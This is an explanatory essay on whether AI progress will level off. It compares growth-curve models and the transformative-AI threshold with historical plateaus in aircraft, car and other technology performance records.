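# Will AI progress level off as cars and aircraft did? The evidence on plateaus, ceilings and runaway growth

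## The argument from plateaus and the reply to it

Most technologies improve quickly while they are young and slowly once they are mature. Cars and aircraft, for example, got much better for decades, but their main abilities have changed little since, and they still carry people and goods as they did at the start. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now improving quickly. Some people expect it to slow down as aircraft did and become one more useful tool. Others expect it to change society as deeply as industrialisation did, and some of them expect the change to come abruptly, once AI systems do most AI research.

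A *plateau*, in what follows, is a long period in which a technology's performance on a given measure stops improving or nearly does. A *ceiling* is the level that the measure approaches but does not pass. Physics may set it, and so may cost, regulation or a lack of demand. With those words in hand, the case for expecting AI to go the way of aircraft runs as follows:

1. Past technologies improved fast and then levelled off.
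2. AI is a technology of that kind.
3. So AI will level off.
4. So AI will neither run away nor transform the world.

The usual evidence for premise 1 is the speed of travel. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* gives the speed of a large ocean liner in 1900 as about 35 kilometres per hour and that of the Boeing 707 in 1958 as 885, with almost no change since. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the same history to make an argument about computing in his talk *Web Design* (2014). He imagined a Boeing engineer in 1965 who had seen airliners become several times faster in his lifetime and would have expected routine supersonic flight by 2014. Cegłowski argued that this did not happen because each gain in speed cost more than the last, supersonic aircraft caused sonic booms and damaged the ozone layer, and existing airliners were good enough. He predicted that, for the same reasons, the internet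 of 2060 would look much like that of 2014. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, applied the story to language models, though he thinks parts of the talk have aged badly.

The argument depends on premise 2 more than the premise's length suggests. *Moore's Curse* argued that microchips are a bad guide to other technologies, because the number of components on a chip doubled about every year and a half while most of the processes that modern life depends on improved by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year. AI runs on microchips, so it is not obvious that its progress will follow the pattern of airliners.

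The futurist Ray Kurzweil disputes step 3. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he accepts that any single technology levels off but holds that a succession of technologies, each building on the last, keeps the overall trend going. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) supports step 3 with a mathematical model in which the product of several S-shaped curves looks exponential until the last curve flattens.

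### The missing premise

Even if steps 1 to 3 are all true, step 4 does not follow, because a technology can level off before it has changed much or long after. The argument needs a further premise, which people who make it seldom state: *AI's ceiling lies below the level of ability at which AI would transform the world.* Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the same reply, that every exponential flattens but not necessarily below the level that matters.

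EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* (2025), written for people who work in universities, asks what would follow if AI did not transform society and language models turned out to be "a plateau technology". It treats these as one possibility, but they are separate, because language models could stop improving either before or after they become capable enough to change most professional work.

Where is the level that matters? The usual definition comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The *transformative threshold* is the level of ability at which AI would do that. Because the definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added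 a more detailed one, and any of these would satisfy it:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

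Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI deliberately allows for systems that lack many human abilities but have their effect through a few important fields, for instance by reading the scientific literature, forming hypotheses and designing experiments.

The threshold is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from clear what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean in practice. Open Philanthropy itself found that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" has made the comparison sound routine. So two people can agree about how good AI will get but disagree about whether it will be transformative, because one has a much smaller upheaval in mind.

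### The shapes growth can take

The idea that AI might "run away" goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He did not specify in that passage how fast the explosion would be or where it would end. Later writers have proposed both speeds and end points, using curves that behave very differently.

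In the table, A is ability, t is time, A₀ is ability at the start and K is the ceiling. The constants k and c determine how fast ability grows, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | A = A₀ exp(kt) | Ability grows by the same percentage every year, for ever. |
| Logistic (S-curve, sigmoid) | A = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1) exp(−kt)) | Ability starts out nearly exponential, then flattens towards K. |
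| Super-exponential (one example) | A = A₀ exp(ct²) | The percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. |
| Singular (one example) | A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t) | Ability passes every finite level before a fixed date. |

People who say that every exponential levels off have the logistic curve in mind. Its rate of change is kA − kA²/K. While A is small compared with K, the second term is negligible and the curve is nearly exponential. Growth stops speeding up at the *inflection point*, where A is half of K. As A approaches K, the second term nearly cancels the first and the curve levels off.

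Singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date, is the extreme form of super-exponential growth, and many discussions treat the two as the same. The philosopher Toby Ord separates them in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, it would follow roughly exp(0.05t²), which is very fast but finite at every date. By contrast, in a model of Nick Bostrom's that Thorstad cites as an example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and the curve goes to infinity at month 18.

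David Thorstad, also a philosopher and among the most careful critics of such models, offers world population as a good cautionary example. Population had been growing faster and faster when, in 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to it that reached infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that population would instead flatten at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad concludes that accelerating growth often slows down, which is true and important. He also calls the final effect on population "relatively modest". It is modest compared with infinity, but 11 billion is about seven times the 1.6 billion of 1900, and hardly anyone would call the difference between those two worlds small.

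"Nothing grows to infinity" is a sound objection, but few people expect AI's ability to become literally infinite. Ord writes that he is "not sure whether anyone working in this field believes this will actually happen". People who use singular models, which reach infinity at a finite date, generally expect them to fail before that date. They claim only that such a curve might fit a substantial part of the growth better than an exponential would. If ability levelled off many factors of ten above its starting point, the singular curve might fit for only a short time and still cover most of the increase.

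All of these shapes depend on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Scores on a percentage test can't exceed 100, so a plateau near the top may show only that the test has too few hard questions.

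### A worked example

Suppose ability starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, and the transformative threshold is 100. Without a ceiling, ability after t years is 2ᵗ, so it reaches 100 after 6.6 years. The comparison case adds a ceiling but keeps the same early pace.

| Ceiling | Ability after 3 years | Ability after 10 years | Reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 8.0 | 1,024 | after 6.6 years |
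| 1,000,000 | 8.0 | 1,023 | after 6.6 years |
| 200 | 7.7 | 167 | after 7.6 years |
| 50 | 7.0 | 48 | never |

A ceiling of a million makes no practical difference to the date, and a ceiling of 200, twice the threshold, delays it by only one year. For any ceiling K above 100, the wait in years is the base-2 logarithm of 100(K − 1)/(K − 100). The delay is long only when K is barely above the threshold. With a ceiling of 101, for example, the wait is 13.3 years. If the ceiling is below 100, growth never reaches the threshold. The outcome therefore depends on the ceiling's height, and step 3 establishes only that a ceiling exists.

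In the column for year three, the curve that will never lead to transformation is at 7.0, and the one that will lead to it within five more years is at 7.7. Anyone who measured ability with an error of 10 per cent would struggle to tell them apart.

A singular curve that starts at the same rate of growth passes 100 after about 1.43 years and goes to infinity about five days later. Presumably something would halt it before then. If it stopped at 200, growth would have ended, as the plateau argument says, but only after the curve had passed the threshold.

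The numbers are invented, since nobody has a scale of general ability on which AI stands at 1 and the industrial revolution at 100. The example shows only which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

### Sudden, unbounded, transformative

Step 4 also combines several claims. Progress might be sudden (a large gain in a short time), unbounded (in the strict sense, singular growth), or transformative. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

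Growth can be sudden and still level off below the threshold. If the curve with a ceiling of 50 ran ten times faster, ability would rise from 1 to 48 in a single year and then level off. But Ord notes that if AI made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old human pace, with many of the dangers of an explosion and no change in the curve's basic shape.

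If the curve with a ceiling of 200 is slowed by the same factor, ability doubles about once a decade at first, crosses 100 after 76 years and then levels off. That change is transformative, but it is neither sudden nor unlimited. The industrial revolution also took generations.

Whether unbounded growth is impossible, or even dramatic, depends on the quantity being measured. Suppose a program sorts invoices, and the share it sorts correctly climbs at a steady pace until it reaches 100 per cent. As it does, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity. By that measure, which engineers commonly use, growth has been singular. Yet accuracy rose no faster at the end than at the beginning, and the result is just a reliable invoice sorter. Ord uses the same two measures to warn that some infinities come from the way people count.

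A levelling off therefore contradicts only one of the three claims, that growth is unbounded. A ceiling on some measure of ability would limit growth on that measure, but it would leave open how quickly AI reaches the ceiling and what it can do once there.

The better sceptical writers keep to this limit. Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. He sets aside weaker claims about AI's economic effects, which he considers contentious but worth serious consideration. Even if his argument succeeds completely, a slower transformation is still possible.

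### Stating the premise openly

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on an effective altruism forum, does supply the missing premise by arguing that the ceiling is low. It grants that a limit reached only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would be "a bit too late for us". But it argues that chips, algorithms, training data, the pace of experiments and the unpredictability of the world will all hold AI back at about the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". It describes the probable upper limit as something like a very intelligent person who has all of human knowledge in their head.

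A commenter on the post agrees that growth will look like a sigmoid but thinks it will top out far above human level. He argues that neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second while computers run much faster, and that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal. This disagreement is more useful than one about whether exponentials end, because evidence can bear on it. Both those who expect AI to transform the world and those who doubt it need a reason for placing the ceiling above or below the level required for that.

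Even under the low ceiling, AI would plausibly pass Karnofsky's test about jobs and wages, provided that it cost no more than the people it replaced. It would have the abilities of a very intelligent person who knows everything humans know, and it could run in as many copies as there were computers for it. The post's author seems partly to agree, since he expects that laws will have to change and that societies may even treat AIs as citizens, but he rules out AI overpowering humans overnight. A margin of one order of magnitude is also wide. If the best guess for the ceiling in the worked example were 100, the range would run from 10 to 1,000, with the threshold in the middle.

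## Case histories: aircraft and cars

Aircraft did stop getting faster, but the date depends on which aircraft one counts. People usually quote the official speed record for crewed aircraft with piston or jet engines. On their first flight in 1903, the Wright brothers covered the ground at only 11 kilometres per hour (km/h) because they were flying into the wind. They estimated their speed through the air at about 50 km/h. The table gives the record at later dates.

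| End of | Record (km/h) | Gain over ten years | Aircraft | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 110 | | Blériot XI | Piston |
| 1920 | 313 | × 2.9 | Nieuport-Delage 29V | Piston |
| 1930 | 576 | × 1.8 | Supermarine S.6 (seaplane) | Piston |
| 1940 | 755 | × 1.3 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston |
| 1950 | 1,080 | × 1.4 | F-86 Sabre | Jet |
| 1960 | 2,456 | × 2.3 | F-106 Delta Dart | Jet |
| 1970 | 3,332 | × 1.4 | YF-12A | Jet |
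| 1980 | 3,530 | × 1.06 | SR-71 Blackbird | Jet |

The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set the last of these records in July 1976, and nobody has beaten it in the fifty years since.

Progress had already slowed once, in the 1930s. A propeller's tips move faster than the aircraft does, so they are the first part to have problems near the speed of sound. The piston-engine speed record set in 1939 stood for thirty years, and the best speed since, set in 2017, is only 13 per cent higher. A forecaster in 1939 would have been right to expect propeller aircraft to level off, but badly wrong to expect the same of aircraft in general, because jets more than tripled the record in the next twenty years.

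Other ways of counting give other plateaus, or none.

| What one counts | Fastest so far (km/h) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Piston-engined seaplanes | 709 | 1934 |
| Crewed rocket planes (X-15) | 7,274 | 1967 |
| Crewed capsules returning from space (Apollo 10) | 39,897 | 1969 |
| Crewed jets (SR-71) | 3,530 | 1976 |
| Uncrewed aircraft with air-breathing engines (X-43A) | 10,870 | 2004 |
| Uncrewed gliders (HTV-2, unofficial) | 21,245 | 2010 |
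| Electric aircraft, including drones | 658 | 2025 |

The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber in midair, flew twice as fast as the SR-71 and did so nine years earlier. If rocket planes count, progress in crewed flight therefore ended in the 1960s, though uncrewed aircraft made large gains as late as 2010.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record to illustrate a run of technologies that each reach a limit and give way to the next. Alexander calls the last of them "ramjets" and says they max out at around 3,500 km/h. That matches the speed of the SR-71, but the SR-71 had turbojets. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its forward motion to compress the incoming air, so it produces no thrust at a standstill. The SR-71's turbojets let it take off from ordinary runways, although at high speed part of the air bypassed each engine's core and the engine worked somewhat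 like a ramjet.

Ramjets can also fly faster than 3,500 km/h. The uncrewed Lockheed X-7 passed 4,600 km/h on ramjet power in the 1950s, and the X-43A used a *scramjet*, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic throughout. Alexander's general point about successive technologies still holds. His suggestion that a smart engineer could have worked out the top speed of ramjets is weaker, because 3,500 km/h was never a limit on the engine. It is the official speed record for a crewed jet, which also depends on what people have paid to build.

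### Airliners and Concorde

The plateau came earlier for passengers, and at a much lower speed. *Web Design* gives the speeds of typical airliners as 170 km/h in the 1920s (the Junkers G-24), 333 km/h in the 1930s (the DC-3), 480 km/h in the 1940s (the Boeing Stratocruiser) and nearly 1,000 km/h in the 1950s (the Boeing 707). The Boeing 787, the most advanced airliner at the time of the talk, flies at about 900 km/h.

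Aircraft makers in the 1960s expected airliners to keep getting faster. Boeing gave its best engineers to the 2707, a supersonic airliner designed to fly at about 2,900 km/h. According to Cegłowski, the company's second-string team designed the 747 as a stopgap that airlines would convert to carry freight once the 2707 arrived, and gave it a hump to make freight easier to load. Pan Am was taking reservations for flights to the Moon and had more than 90,000 names on its waiting list. Congress stopped funding the 2707 in 1971, and the 747 stayed in service for decades.

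Britain and France did finish a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003 at about twice the speed of sound. Its fastest flight on a regular route, in February 1996, was at 2,010 km/h. The Soviet Tu-144 was faster in tests, but Cegłowski says it proved too loud and unreliable for passengers and ended up carrying fruit and vegetables from Central Asia. No supersonic airliner has replaced either of them, so the top speed available to passengers has fallen by more than half since 2003 rather than levelling off.

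### Cars

The land speed record has stopped rising and then started again several times. Some milestones follow, the early ones from Wikipedia's *Land speed record* and the later ones from the Norwegian encyclopedia Store norske leksikon.

| Year | Speed (km/h) | Vehicle | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 205 | Stanley Rocket | Steam |
| 1909 | 203 | Benz | Petrol engine |
| 1939 | 595 | Railton | Petrol engines |
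| 1947 | 634 | Railton Mobil Special | Petrol engines |
| 1964 | 649 | Bluebird CN7 | Turbine driving the wheels |
| 1965 | 967 | Spirit of America | Jet |
| 1970 | 1,015 | Blue Flame | Rocket |
| 1983 | 1,020 | Thrust2 | Jet |
| 1997 | 1,228 | ThrustSSC | Jet |

The land speed record plateaued for 12 years from 1909, 24 years from 1939 and 27 years from 1970, according to *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. The group identified plateaus by eye, and the record still rose during the second and third. John Cobb raised his own record from 369.7 to 394.2 miles per hour in 1947, according to American Heritage's *1947 Fifty Years Ago* (2025), and Thrust2 beat Blue Flame's record by less than 2 per cent midway through the third plateau. AI Impacts' data series ends in 1997, and the record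 set that year still stands. At almost 29 years, the current plateau is the longest.

The land speed record rose fastest in the 1960s. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts progress at 1.8 miles per hour a year just before jet cars took over and 164 just after. Part of that jump came from a change in the rules. Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 656 km/h in September 1963, but his speed was at first unofficial because the car had only three wheels and the engine did not drive them. In December 1964 the two governing bodies agreed to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels. The best speed for cars whose engines drive the wheels has risen only from 649 km/h in 1964 to 745 in 2018. So whether the second plateau ended in a leap or in slow growth depends on whether jet cars count.

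Ordinary driving speeds have not risen as much as the top speeds of cars. In 2019 a test driver reached 490 km/h in a Bugatti of a model built for sale, but most countries limit traffic on their fastest roads to 130 km/h or less.

### Distance from Earth

Crewed altitude is often cited as the starkest example of a plateau. Apollo 13 set the record of 248,655 miles in 1970 as it passed behind the Moon, and it stood until the four astronauts of Artemis II went farther on 6 April 2026. NASA (2026) expected them to reach about 252,756 miles. AI Impacts (2023) described crewed altitude as flat since 1970, which is now slightly out of date.

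The record rose by only 1.6 per cent in 56 years, which hardly counts as a resumption of progress. But the gain was small because of geography as much as technology. Both crews looped around the Moon, so how far they got depended largely on where the Moon was. The next obvious destination is Mars, which even at its closest is more than a hundred times as far away, so the record will probably stay almost flat until a crew goes there.

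### What stopped them

Air resistance makes speed expensive. The force that air exerts on a moving vehicle is roughly

D = ½ ρ C A v²,

where ρ is the density of the air, A the vehicle's frontal area, v its speed and C a number that depends on its shape. Energy per kilometre rises with the force, so it goes up with the square of speed. Power is force times speed:

P = ½ ρ C A v³.

Going twice as fast therefore takes about four times the energy per kilometre and eight times the power.

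Engineers can reduce the power needed by changing the car's shape. The Benz of 1909 had 200 horsepower and reached 203 km/h. Cobb's car of 1947 was 3.1 times as fast, which by the cube rule should have taken about 6,100 horsepower. It had only 2,500, from two engines, because its streamlined aluminium skin cut the drag. But a designer can't streamline a car indefinitely. Raising the speed of Cobb's car from 634 km/h to ThrustSSC's 1,228 km/h would take at least 18,000 horsepower, and in practice far more, because C rises steeply near the speed of sound. Wheels impose another limit, because they can push the car only as hard as the tyres grip.

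Aircraft can also climb into thinner air, which lowers ρ, but fast ones then meet a second problem. Air that a moving aircraft brings to rest heats up to about

T × (1 + 0.2 M²),

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At cruising height the outside air is at about −56 °C. The air at the nose of an ordinary airliner, at Mach 0.85, reaches −25 °C. At Concorde's Mach 2 it reaches 117 °C, and at the SR-71's Mach 3.3 about 415 °C, which is far too hot for the aluminium alloys that airliners use.

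None of these formulas sets a maximum speed for aircraft. They show that the expense of flying rises steeply with speed, and people decided how much they would pay. Cegłowski writes that the Air Force flew supersonic over Oklahoma City for six months before it accepted that constant sonic booms bothered people. American regulators banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. This left Concorde mainly with ocean routes, where few passengers would pay several times the fare to cross in three hours instead of six. Legal limits can also be lifted, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered the regulators to repeal the ban.

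On the road, the main limit on a car's speed is legal, though the law has physical reasons behind it. Braking distance and crash energy both rise with the square of speed, so a car takes four times the distance to brake to a stop from 260 km/h as from 130 km/h.

| Measure | What stopped it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller aircraft | Propeller tips near the speed of sound | Physical |
| Crewed jets | Heat and fuel, and no customer for anything faster | Economic, with physics setting the price |
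| Airliners | Fuel, fares, noise and the ban over land | Economic and legal |
| Cars driven through their wheels | Drag and the grip of tyres | Mostly physical |
| Ordinary cars | Speed limits and the danger of crashes | Legal |
| Crewed distance from Earth | Governments' unwillingness to pay | Political |

AI Impacts also suggests that progress can plateau because researchers sometimes leave for other work. Several of the plateaus it lists fall in the Second World War, presumably including the land speed plateau that began in 1939.

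Only two of the six rows describe mainly physical limits, and each limit applied to one design rather than the whole field. Jet engines overcame the propeller's limit in aircraft, and jets and rockets later overcame the limit of driven wheels in cars. The plateaus that have lasted longest without a successor are those where nobody wanted the next improvement enough to pay for it. This complicates both sides of the argument about AI, because a technology can stop improving well short of what physics allows, but nobody can find the stopping point by studying the machine alone.

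### What went on improving

Aircraft makers and airlines turned to other goals when they gave up on speed. In *We need to go beyond the web*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) replied to Cegłowski that the market had chosen slower, safer and cheaper flights. He wrote that fares had fallen by half in real terms over the previous few decades, despite more expensive fuel and higher taxes, and that there were about twice as many flights as in the 1970s.

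These are a blogger's round numbers, but the first, a halving over thirty or forty years, is a fall of about 2 per cent a year, which is within the range that *Moore's Curse* gave for most of the processes modern life depends on. A plot of top speed alone would miss this improvement and others. New airliners burn much less fuel per passenger than the first jets did, and in the United States, deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than nine-tenths since the 1920s.

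### The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

People at the time had reason to make bold forecasts, because cautious ones had just failed. Shortly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted that people would reach space by 1968 and the Moon in about 2000. In January 1960 *Look* magazine pooled expert opinion and predicted 1961 for space and 1967 to 1969 for the Moon, and both predictions proved right.

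In a 1961 essay, now online as part of *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (2011), the former rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the top speed of vehicles from walking pace through horses, ships, trains and aircraft to rockets. He saw that each kind of vehicle levelled off, but a faster kind had always taken over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. It bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth would be a straight line. The growth was therefore super-exponential, and Stine took it to be singular in the sense used earlier, predicting that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", if not sooner.

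Stine had some reason to trust the curve, because it had already passed a hard test. He reports that members of the Air Force's research office drew the same curve in 1953 and used it to predict that something would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. The curve later failed. In 1982 the fastest any crew had travelled was still the 39,897 km/h of Apollo 10, about 1/27,000 of the speed of light.

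He wrongly assumed that another vehicle would always turn up. He could not tell from the curve what it would be, and he admitted that he had "no idea how we are going to achieve near-infinite speed". Physicists had known for half a century that nothing outruns light, so he could have ruled out infinite speed. That would not have helped him much in dating the plateau, since the speed of light is thousands of times higher than the speed at which crewed vehicles levelled off. The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein did better on the light-speed limit. In 1952, as the magazine Black Gate recounts, he too drew an ever-steeper curve of progress, but he listed faster-than-light travel among the things that nobody would achieve by 2000.

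Stine extrapolated other trends as well, and predicted that:

- anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents;
- by 1981 a single person would control as much energy as the Sun gives off;
- by 1970 a computer, or several linked together, might have as many circuits as he thought the brain had, about four billion.

Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, a post to a mailing list of futurists, used the essay to warn against naive extrapolation. Yet he credited Stine with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power, and he thought that in overall outline Stine "might be more right than wrong". Stine stood by the essay when Damien Broderick (1996), answering Sullivan, asked Stine about it. Stine replied with the title of its sequel: science fiction is *still* too conservative.

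Forecasts about information technology from the same decade were much more accurate. The economist John Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, describes a 1967 report by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, on changes that would "almost certainly" happen by the end of the century. The report, also based on historic trends, forecast high-speed data processing, real-time banking and credit systems, facsimile machines and personal pagers, with two-way pocket phones as a more daring possibility. Extrapolation in the 1960s therefore failed for travel speed but did well for computing, which is a reason to be careful about applying the lesson of aircraft to AI.

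### Cegłowski's case for computing

Cegłowski did carry it over, and his argument is better than the slogan that every exponential ends. He argues that speed had stopped being worth its price, and that the designers had forgotten to ask what they were building the planes for. He does not claim that engineers ran out of ability. The American Valkyrie bomber and the SR-71 both flew at three times the speed of sound, and Concorde carried passengers for decades.

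He thought that computing had reached the same point. Processor clock speeds kept climbing until about 2005. Then Intel found that a planned 7-gigahertz chip gave off 150 watts of heat, and it began putting more processors on each chip instead of making them faster. Meanwhile, customers moved to laptops and phones that were less powerful than their old desktops, and did not mind. He said Intel could probably make a 20-gigahertz chip, as Boeing could make a Mach 3 airliner, but it wouldn't, because most people had no use for one.

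This described the personal computer of 2014 well but was a poor guide to AI. Cegłowski told his audience that serious researchers would call progress in AI "slow and linear", and he mocked the idea of dangerous machines by pointing out that the state of the art in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons. He assumed that demand for computing came from people who browse the web and take pictures. They did have enough computing power, but the people who train AI models turned out to want vastly more.

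His question about purpose is still the right one. A traveller who can reach any city within a day gains little from a faster aircraft. AI progress would stop for the same reason only if better answers, designs or software were no longer worth paying for, and it isn't clear why that would happen at any particular level of ability.

### Function and effect

Cars and airliners still do the job they did at the start. Some people infer from this that AI will also keep doing roughly what it does now, and that the world will absorb it without much trouble.

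The premise is true of cars, at least at that level of description, but their effects were enormous. Once most households owned a car, people could live far from work and from any railway. Shops moved to the edge of town, and lorries delivered to places that trains had never served. Governments rebuilt city centres around roads and parking. All of this happened because cars became cheap and reliable and hundreds of millions of people bought one, even though the car's function stayed the same.

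Top speed had very little to do with how cars changed cities and work. The Benz that Victor Hémery drove in 1909 was already faster than the law now allows on almost any road in the world, and nearly all of those changes came later, from cars that people drove more slowly. In much of the world, mass air travel also began only after airliners had stopped getting faster. Cegłowski recalls that when he flew out of Warsaw in 1981, two decades after that, the airport had perhaps ten flights a day.

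A loose enough description can also make a technology's function sound constant. A printing press, for example, has only ever put ink on paper. Similarly, the statement that AI will only ever turn inputs into outputs would remain true even if an AI system did all the world's scientific research.

The car does not prove the opposite case either. Its effects took half a century or more to arrive, and they depended on people building roads and fuel stations and passing laws. Not everyone would agree that the car was transformative in Karnofsky's sense, since it was arguably one of many products of the industrial revolution, not a second revolution of the same size.

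## Data on many technologies: plateaus, restarts and jumps

People think of aircraft and cars as examples because they levelled off, so they are a poor guide to how often technologies do. Jeffrey Heninger looked at a wider range in a short study for AI Impacts, cited above for the dates of the land speed plateaus. He examined eleven measures of performance, ten of them over at least fifty years, and found that progress on every one had at some time stopped or slowed sharply.

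| Measure | Years of data | Start of each plateau (length in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency of farm tractors | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30, to the end of the data) |
| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10, to the end) |
| Crewed altitude | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53, to the end) |
| Land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
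| Height of structures | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
| Energy of particle accelerators | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20), both slowdowns |
| Intensity of artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Capacity of optical fibre, times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Span of bridges | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

Heninger counts 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average, and 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average. By his dates, plateaus take up about 45 per cent of the years in the data.

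But at least fourteen of the eighteen plateaus ended before the data did. The clear exceptions are tractors, steam plants after 1960 and crewed altitude, which has since risen slightly with Artemis II. Locomotives are doubtful because their data stop at about the same time as the plateau. Premise 1 of the plateau argument, that past technologies improved fast and then levelled off, therefore holds for all eleven measures, but at least nine of them later improved again.

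### How far to trust the count

Because Heninger judged the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis, another person might mark them differently. The long plateau in bridge spans, for example, includes a new record in 1964, when the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York beat the Golden Gate by 18 metres. The two entries for particle accelerators are periods when progress slowed but never stopped.

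Eight of the eleven series are records, which can mislead because they never fall. Suppose a field makes no progress and each year's best result depends only on luck. The chance that year n beats every earlier year is 1/n, so the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, or 2.9 in the first ten years and only 2.3 in the next ninety. On a graph, this would look like a burst of progress followed by a long plateau. Luck can't explain gains as large as those in Heninger's series, but it might explain some of the shorter flat stretches.

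The choice of series also matters. Three come from Devendra Sahal's *Patterns of Technological Innovation* (1981). The other eight come from AI Impacts' own search for technology measures that might have jumped suddenly. Measures that move in jumps stay flat between them, so the sample probably overstates how much time technologies spend on plateaus.

With these reservations, the study is good evidence that plateaus lasting decades are common and that many of them end. It gives no usable probability that a new technology will level off by a given date. The average period of progress lasted 20 years, but individual periods ranged from 5 to 78 years, so we can't assume that AI progress will level off 20 years after the boom began.

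### Why progress stops and starts again

Heninger lists six possible causes:

- Physics sets a limit.
- Engineers exhaust a basic design.
- The system around a technology has no room for a larger version of it.
- Prices change. If fuel gets cheap, for example, farmers have less reason to want an efficient tractor.
- Researchers move to other problems.
- Governments regulate.

He mostly leaves open which cause produced which plateau, and even the physical limits need care. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂ can turn at most

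1 − T₂/T₁

of that heat into work, with both temperatures in kelvins. Steam at 540 °C and cooling water at 30 °C would allow 63 per cent. American steam plants levelled off at about a third on average, because hotter steam required alloys that cost more than the extra efficiency was worth. The plateau came at roughly half of what physics allowed.

The idea of an exhausted design comes from Sahal, who argued that work in a field usually follows a *technological guidepost*, a basic design whose essential features stay fixed while engineers make many small improvements to it. Progress stops once engineers have built the best version of the design, and resumes when somebody introduces a different one. The entry on the term in TheoryHub, an online guide to academic theories, describes a guidepost as a sign "charting the course of future innovation activity". Sahal returned to the subject in *Technological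 guideposts and innovation avenues* (1985).

In hindsight, propeller aircraft and jets fit Sahal's account well. The account gives a reason to expect that a plateau may end, but an engineer in the middle of one cannot use it to tell whether a better design exists or when anyone will find it.

The most dramatic case is the intensity of light, meaning the power that falls on each square centimetre. Lasers raised the record by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years before 1976, doubling it about every six months, but the record then stayed the same for 19 years. Physicists could not make a pulse much stronger without damaging the amplifier it passed through. In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou solved this problem by stretching the pulse out in time, amplifying it while it was long and weak, and then squeezing it short again. The record began to rise rapidly again in the 1990s.

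AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* estimates that the best lasers are 16 orders of magnitude more intense than the brightest earlier source. If both estimates are right, about six of those orders of magnitude came after lasers seemed to have finished improving. The figures are rough because one physicist inferred many of them and nobody else checked his work. Optics and Photonics News' *Intensity Hike Might Bust the Vacuum* reports that a group led by physicists in Britain showed in 2026 that carefully shaping laser pulses should raise intensity by many more orders of magnitude.

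### One S-curve or several

*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, 2005) tested how performance improved in fourteen technologies across four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. It found irregular steps, with long spells of no improvement followed by sharp gains. Textbooks on innovation used to teach that a new technology follows a single S-curve, which starts below the old technology's, crosses it once and ends above it, but in this study the curves of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or not at all.

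Their sample is small and comes entirely from electronics, but it supports the same conclusion as Heninger's. This makes the S-curve a risky forecasting tool, since a manager who mistook the first plateau for maturity might abandon a technology just before it improved.

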